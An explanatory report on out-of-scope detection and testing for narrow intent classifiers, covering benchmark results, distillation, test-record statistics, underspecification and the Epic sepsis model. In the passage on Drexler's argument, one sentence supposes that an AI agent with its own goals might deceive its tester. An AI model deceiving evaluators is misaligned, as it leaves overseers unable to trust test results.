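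Haiku did better than the word-count classifier on noisy speech, but this test didn't include RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 CLINC150 requests into synthetic speech, added white noise and transcribed the recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition model. On clean speech, Haiku scored 98.3% and the word-count classifier 92.5%. When the noise was as loud as the speech, Whisper got about 29% of the words wrong, and Haiku's score fell to 92.5% and the classifier's to 80.0%. The classifier only counts words, so it has little other information to use when they are wrong. RoBERTa also uses context, so it might do better.

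### Requests that closely resemble the service's own

Many out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are easy for a service with a narrow subject to recognise. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* and found that only four were about banking and none were about credit cards. A bank's customers are more likely to ask its chatbot for a banking service it doesn't support than for something unrelated to banking.

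To test such requests, Zhang and colleagues removed some intents from the training data and used them as out-of-scope requests. For instance, a banking classifier learned "pay bill" and "bill balance" but not "bill due". They trained five models on a few examples per intent and used a confidence threshold. These are the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, with ten examples per intent:

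| Service | In-scope accuracy, unrelated requests (%) | Unrelated requests caught (%) | In-scope accuracy, related requests (%) | Related requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | 89.2 | 95.6 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | 87.5 | 94.6 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Banking77, 50 intents | 70.3 | 94.0 | 59.7 | 79.1 |

Recall is much higher here than in the comparison with Haiku, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and recall. At that threshold, the classifier also declines many in-scope requests. Judging by its recall and precision in the 10-intent banking service, it declined about 9% of them when the out-of-scope requests were unrelated to banking, and about 23% when they were related.

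A real service would probably do worse, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each kind of out-of-scope request. A service receives both kinds and usually has one threshold. If the developer sets that threshold using unrelated requests, the service will let through more of the related ones, because the classifier tends to give them higher confidence.

More training data does not necessarily solve this. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the available in-scope examples instead of five per intent, its confidence on related out-of-scope requests rose. They suspected that it relied on words shared by similar intents, so they hid the five most common shared words in each confusing pair of intents, but most of the confusion remained. For one request reduced to "my water" and a blank, RoBERTa predicted "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Either the remaining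 words were still misleading, or the model assigns high confidence even when the input contains almost no evidence.

Haiku's advantage on CLINC150 may not extend to these requests. To recognise that "bill due" is not covered by "bill balance", a general model needs the exact boundary between the intents, which a list of short labels doesn't always make clear.

### Compact detectors

A small classifier can get much better at declining out-of-scope requests without help from a large model at run time. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that converts each request into numbers with two sentence encoders, one general and one adapted to the subject, and classifies the result with a small network. The network has an extra out-of-scope class, and the detector also declines any request when its confidence is below 0.7.

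The out-of-scope training examples take little effort to produce. Some are questions from SQuAD. The others are mixtures of the representations of two requests with different intents:

h_out = θ · h_b + (1 − θ) · h_a

Here h_a and h_b are the two representations and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixtures lie between known intents, where confusion is most likely.

Rashwan and colleagues trained detectors on a quarter, half or three quarters of a dataset's intents and tested whether they declined requests with the remaining intents, along with CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. With a quarter of the intents known, 80% of the CLINC150 test requests are out of scope, so a detector that declined everything would get an F1 of 89 for detecting out-of-scope requests. The table therefore shows results with three quarters known. DA-ADB learns a boundary around each intent, and the local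 outlier factor flags requests that are unusually isolated from the training examples.

| F1 (%) | CLINC150, known intents | CLINC150, out of scope | Banking77, known intents | Banking77, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 83.7 | 63.9 | 85.0 | 46.1 |
| Local outlier factor | 87.2 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 54.2 |
| DA-ADB | 88.4 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 69.4 |
| Extra class with mixed examples | 86.7 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 59.9 |
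| DROID | 93.2 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 |

The methods' scores differ much less on known intents than on out-of-scope requests. Distance methods can also fail badly on a new dataset. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, the local outlier factor had an F1 of 5.2 on out-of-scope requests.

DROID trains only about 1.5 million parameters, but the whole system is much larger because it runs both encoders on every request. Much of its advantage comes from the adapted encoder, which had trained on unlabelled text from CLINC150. In a separate comparison, replacing it with an unadapted encoder lowered F1 on Banking77's out-of-scope requests from 90.5 to 83.8. If the unlabelled text included the held-out intents, those intents were not entirely new to DROID when it was tested on CLINC150.

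A large model can also write the training examples. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs of a service description and a user's message, about half of them off-topic. The researchers used about 17,000 of these, mainly to train and validate small classifiers. These classifiers read the description along with the message, so a developer could in principle use them for a new service without retraining.

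### Passing uncertain requests to a large model

Zaera and colleagues built a system around DistilBERT that passes only uncertain requests to a large model:

1. DistilBERT predicts an intent, and a distance method measures how unfamiliar the request is.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, the service uses DistilBERT's prediction.
3. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents and either picks one or answers that none fits.

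Llama's fine-tuning data contained just five requests per intent and no real out-of-scope examples. Each request appeared twice, once with DistilBERT's top three intents and once with three wrong intents, where the right answer was "none".

On three public datasets from live chatbots, average F1 was 0.722 when the system sent the fewest requests to the large model, 0.761 when it sent more, and 0.757 when it sent all of them. Using the large model for everything was therefore no better than using it selectively. Fine-tuning made a larger difference. On messages from the company's own booking system, it raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40% to 70% when Llama handled every message. But only about half of the messages Llama declined were really out of scope, both before and after fine-tuning.

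The large model can correct the small classifier's mistakes only on requests that are sent to it. On messages to a seller of fitness supplements, the strictest threshold sent 70% of the out-of-scope requests to the large model, so the system could not catch more than that. With the loosest threshold, 96% were sent and the system caught 74%. The small classifier is most likely to keep out-of-scope requests that resemble in-scope ones.

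Zaera and colleagues do not report how much time or money their system saves, but Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) timed a similar one in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*. They trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and passed a request to a large model when the five versions' probabilities varied too much. The prompt listed only the most likely intents, enough to cover 85% of BERT's probability. On conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, this cut the average time per request from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds with Llama-3 70B, and from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds with Mixtral. In-scope accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 87.2% for Llama alone.

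Some general models in these experiments were worse than a specialist at declining out-of-scope requests. On the hospital conversations, F1 for out-of-scope requests was 40.7 for BERT, 35.9 for a 70-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, 17.7 for Mixtral and 6.3 for Llama-3 70B. On dialogue from TV shows, BERT scored 49.4 and Llama 11.6. BERT's lead there is weak evidence that it recognises out-of-scope requests well, because it got only 10.5% of in-scope requests right and probably declined most of them. Even so, Llama's scores show that a large general model won't reliably decline just because its prompt allows it to. Passing uncertain requests to such a model can make out-of-scope detection worse. On the TV dialogue, BERT combined with Llama had an F1 of only 7.4.

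### Do distilled students recognise out-of-scope requests?

Only a few studies test whether distilled students recognise out-of-scope requests. In *Trust the uncertain teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT teacher and smaller students on Banking77, then measured how well each student's confidence separated banking requests from those in other datasets. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random in-scope request gets higher confidence than a random out-of-scope one, so guessing scores 50%.

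With CLINC150 as the source of out-of-scope requests, AUROC ranged from 79.1% for TinyBERT to 94.5% for students trained with CUD, Kim and colleagues' own method. Students with similar accuracy on banking requests could still differ in how well they detected out-of-scope ones. A six-layer student trained with another method, CKD, had 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for CUD and 93.7% for the teacher. If the reported measure has its usual definition, then at a threshold that accepts 95% of banking requests, the CKD student would also accept 39% of the CLINC150 requests and the CUD student 24%.

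CUD trains the teacher to make less confident predictions on hard or misclassified examples. If the teacher's top choice is still wrong, the method moves some of that choice's probability to the correct intent before the student learns from the prediction. For example, if the teacher gives 0.6 to the wrong intent and 0.3 to the correct one, the standard settings move 0.21, leaving the wrong intent with 0.39 and the correct one with 0.51.

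This student's confidence ranks requests well but is far too low. On Banking77, its expected calibration error was 35.9%, compared with 3.9% for a student trained with another method. Kim and colleagues do not report AUROC for the teacher or for a student trained without one, so their results show that the distillation method matters but cannot show whether distillation itself helps.

Other studies compare students with their teachers more directly, though not on customer requests. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), student image classifiers were about as good as their teachers at recognising images from outside the training distribution, even when the two had different architectures. Students also benefited when their teachers had trained on examples of such images. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*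 (2025) describes a student text classifier that separated Amazon reviews from other text better than its teacher did. The paper attributes this to a side effect of the training or of the student's design, so developers can't assume that other students will outperform their teachers.

The effect of distillation can also depend on how the service detects out-of-scope inputs. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), when detection used a confidence threshold, distilled image models did better than ordinary ones. With a distance-based method, distillation improved one model's performance by 27% and worsened another's by 9%.

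## Testing a narrow service: what a bounded task makes checkable

A developer can list everything an intent classifier can do, even though customers will ask for things not on the list. No such list is possible for a general model that writes free text. This may be the best argument for narrow services, because it holds even if they are no more accurate.

### The case for narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues at length that even very advanced AI need not be a single general agent. It could be a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Most of the work is about superintelligent systems, but its points about testing apply equally to a small classifier.

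Drexler separates developing a service from running it. Development can use huge amounts of data and computing power, but the finished product doesn't keep learning, so developers can test it extensively before release. The product can be a fixed function with one kind of input and one kind of output, such as a translator that turns one string of text into another. Developers can also test each component separately and reuse the ones that work. The same skill is harder to test inside an agent with its own goals, because the agent might have a reason to deceive the tester.

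Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task removes abilities the task doesn't need, because keeping them takes resources. He lists distillation among the ways to limit how much information a system holds. But text-generating reasoning students distilled only on maths problems also got better at programming, so training on one task does not guarantee that a student's other abilities stay the same or disappear.

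A narrow task can benefit from broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which benefits from knowing about history, chemistry and sport. He also points out that nobody has had to define translation formally, because the training data and the measure of success define the task implicitly. This makes a service easier to build but harder to test. If the training data are the only definition of the task, a tester cannot look up whether a new kind of input is supposed to work.

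### What a tester can check

A classifier with 150 intents and the option to decline has 151 possible outputs, and the developer can review what the service does after each one. If none of those actions transfers money, no message can make the service transfer money. This is the only guarantee here that holds for every input, in or out of distribution, and it requires no test data. But it doesn't ensure that the classifier picks the right output.

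The developer can also write an input specification, for example "typed messages in English, under 100 words, about one of the 150 listed intents". A program can check the length and, fairly reliably, the language. No simple program can check whether a message is about one of the intents, which is the out-of-scope problem again.

At 2.4 milliseconds per request, the RoBERTa classifier that Rodrigues and Vas timed could process a million messages in 40 minutes, so a developer can rerun a test set of that size after every change. People can't label a million messages, but a program can generate them from a smaller labelled set by adding typing errors or changing names, which shouldn't affect the intent.

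Finally, the developer can freeze the version by keeping a copy of the model's weights, so a test result applies to exactly the model that customers use. With a general model hosted by another company, the developer can stay on the tested version only as long as that company keeps it available.

Most of these advantages don't require a narrow model. A developer can restrict a general model to the same 151 outputs by discarding any other answer, and can freeze it if its weights are public. Drexler's later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies his framework to large language models. His argument therefore supports narrow services more than it supports narrow models.

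### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose a service fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests and no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. With 3,000 tests and no failures, it is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a year in a service that handles a million requests a year.

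The bound is most useful for rare, serious failures, such as closing the account of a customer who asked for a balance. It is little use for ordinary mistakes, because a classifier that is 96% accurate has less than a 2% chance of getting even 100 requests in a row right.

The tests have to be independent. If a developer writes 100 paraphrases of each of 30 messages, they count as closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. The developer also can't fix the failures, rerun the same tests and count the new record as perfect, because the fixes were made for those tests.

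Above all, the test inputs must come from the same source as the inputs the service will receive. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes ordinary testing as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution, and that guarantee does not extend to other data.

### When more inputs fall outside the specification

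Let q be the share of inputs that fall outside the specification, e_in the error rate on inputs inside it and e_out the error rate on the rest. The total error rate is

E = (1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out

Take an invented service that makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of inputs inside its specification and 20% of those outside it. Only q changes in this table:

| Share of inputs outside the specification (q) | Total error rate | Serious mistakes per 100,000 requests | Error rate in an in-distribution test |
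|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 100 | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 299 | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.10% | 1,095 | 0.10% |
| 20% | 4.08% | 4,080 | 0.10% |

When q rises from 1% to 20%, the number of serious mistakes grows almost 14-fold, even though the model and its result on any in-distribution test stay the same. A link to the chatbot from a different page of the company's website, or a new product that customers ask about, is enough to cause this rise. q can also exceed 20%, as it did for the online gaming chatbot.

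A developer who knows nothing about e_out has to assume it could be 100%. The total error rate is then at most e_in + q, so q has to be very small. People can estimate q by reading a random sample of recent requests. If none of 3,000 falls outside the specification, the same 3/n bound puts q below 0.1%. Together with 3,000 perfect in-distribution tests, this puts the total below 0.2% with at least 90% confidence, since each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Few services open to the public would have a q this low, so most developers also need to measure e_out. They need a separate measurement for each kind of unfamiliar input, because a model can handle a new writing style well and a new language badly.

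### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same e_in can have very different e_out, even if the same developer trained them in the same way. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, and every resulting model scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI data. On HANS examples that swap subject and object, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Comparing individual answers on the ordinary test would hardly have revealed the differences between these models. On average, pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on another 526. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found two groups among them, one that made some use of grammar and one that mostly compared words. Training had led the two groups to separate regions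 of possible weights.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these models avoid a shortcut that others rely on and score just as well, but nothing in the procedure favours them. This differs from the case where every model learns a shortcut because it raises the ordinary test score.

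The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 BiT models, changing only the random choices made in training. The figures after "±" are standard deviations between runs.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Accuracy on pixelated images (%) | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Accuracy on images with altered contrast (%) | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
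| Accuracy on ObjectNet (%) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Disagreement between two runs, ImageNet photos of ObjectNet's classes (%) | 24.5 | 9.4 |
| Disagreement between two runs, ObjectNet (%) | 50.9 | 25.3 |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet their accuracy was nearly identical, but two of them gave different answers for half of the photos. Networks can therefore behave differently even when they score equally on shifted data. BiT's broad pretraining made it more accurate and more consistent on ObjectNet, but did not remove the variation.

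Confidence can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in photos of the retina. They compared the calibration of two and found it almost the same on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type could not have chosen between the two classifiers from test results on the other four.

A developer needs a separate test for each weakness that matters, because testing for one known weakness doesn't reveal the others. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 BERT-large models on MNLI, starting from five separately pretrained versions, and their MNLI accuracies were all within about a point of each other. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. Models that coped well with spelling errors were no better than the rest on HANS.

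Some of the variation between runs is noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase task. Error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar data was only 0.21 points. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did just 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing runs by validation score barely helped. Test-set noise is a reason to distrust small differences between runs, but it doesn't explain a range from 0% to 66% on HANS.

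These findings make freezing a version more important. A classifier retrained with the same data and settings is a new model, and the old model's results under distribution shift may not apply to it. A teacher's results may not apply to its student either, so the student needs its own tests even if the teacher passed.

### Can ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Other evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are more informative than this. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary and shifted data. Accuracy on one strongly predicted accuracy on the other for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photos. The relation held across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The line used earlier to measure CLIP's effective robustness is an example of this relation.

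Both findings can be true because they compare different sets of models. Across models whose accuracy ranges from poor to excellent, the more accurate ones usually do better under shift too. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models were within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI, so a line fitted to that trend would predict almost the same HANS score for all of them. Ordinary accuracy is useful for rejecting a bad model but much less useful for choosing between several good ones, which is the choice most developers face.

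Fitting such a line normally requires labelled examples of the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to avoid this, based on how often pairs of models agree:

1. The developer trains several models and measures how often each pair gives the same answer, on ordinary data and on the new data. This requires no labels.
2. If the pairs' agreement rates on the two kinds of data fall on a line, the developer fits that line.
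3. Where accuracy also follows a line, the two lines tend to be nearly the same, so the developer can use the agreement line to predict accuracy on the new data.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ordinary inputs and 75% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. If we skip the rescaling that makes such lines straight, the line through these two points is new = 1.5 × ordinary − 60. A model that is 86% accurate on ordinary data should then be about 69% accurate on the new data.

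The method would probably fail on a test like HANS, because models that share a shortcut agree on the same wrong answers, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows that the answers are wrong. The paper doesn't claim that the relation holds for every shift.

Miller and colleagues found that ordinary test scores correlated less strongly with scores on images with some kinds of artificial damage and on tissue slides from new hospitals. Kannangara and Dutta's two student models for text are another exception, since their ordinary scores were a poor guide to which would do better on other datasets.

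Models that do better on ordinary data can even do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data combines wrong labels with many features irrelevant to the task. Plausibly, a model uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrongly labelled examples, which does little harm while those features stay as they were in training, but more when they change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers.

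The result may matter for distillation because a student trained on a teacher's answers also learns from some wrong labels. But a teacher's mistakes follow patterns, unlike random noise, and nobody seems to have tested whether such mistakes have the same effect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, rather than a neural network or a model distilled from another. Its developers used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers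 Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic's sepsis model has a narrow task and outputs a single number. Epic reported an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Although the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

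Much of the difference came from what counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients. More tests using Epic's definition would not have revealed this problem.

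The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

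Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. With the same definition of sepsis at all four, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

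The new version still needs testing at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

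The result also depends on what counts as one test. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the untuned second version in three hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86. When they instead checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.53 when they also silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do. The tuned versions in Wong and colleagues' study had higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86, on a similar measure with a four-hour window.

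The model's narrow task did help outside researchers measure its failures precisely. Although its formula is proprietary, its output is one number, and the hospital later learns who had sepsis. But nobody had to measure these failures before hospitals started using the model, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### What evidence each kind of model needs

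A general model's failures are harder to list because users can ask it for anything, and it can answer in ways no tester has thought of. The Epic model could miss sepsis or raise a false alarm, but it could not recommend the wrong drug or invent a test result. A general model that gives medical advice could make all four errors.

Free text is also harder to grade. A tester can compare a classifier's output with a label, but a person or another model has to judge a written answer, and the judge will miss some failures. If the judge catches a share s of failures and finds none in n tests, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 3/(s·n). With 3,000 tests and a judge who catches half of the failures, the bound is 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a judge who catches them all.

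| | Specialist classifier | General model limited to the same labels | General model that writes free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | A short list | The same short list | Too many to list |
| Marking an answer | Compare with a label | Compare with a label | A person or another model must judge |
| Inputs outside the specification | Need separate tests | Need separate tests | Often unclear which inputs these are |
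| Freezing the version | Keep the file | Keep the file, if the weights are public | Keep the file, if the weights are public |

Testing a specialist model requires reviewing what each output triggers, labelling a random sample of real requests, and testing each likely kind of unfamiliar input separately. After release, someone has to keep reading samples of requests to see whether q has changed.

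A general model limited to the same labels needs the same evidence. Its e_out may be lower than the narrow model's, but the tester can't assume so, because some general models were worse than BERT at declining out-of-scope requests. The value of q can determine which of the two makes fewer errors overall, as the break-even share for RoBERTa and Claude Haiku showed.

For a general model that writes free text, a random sample of real requests still gives a valid estimate of how often it fails on them, since the 3/n bound doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible. But a sample of 3,000 may contain no examples of a rare use that could do serious harm, so testers also have to search deliberately for failures in such uses. Finding one shows that the model can fail in that way, but finding none gives no bound like 3/n, because the testers chose the inputs instead of drawing them at random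 from real use.
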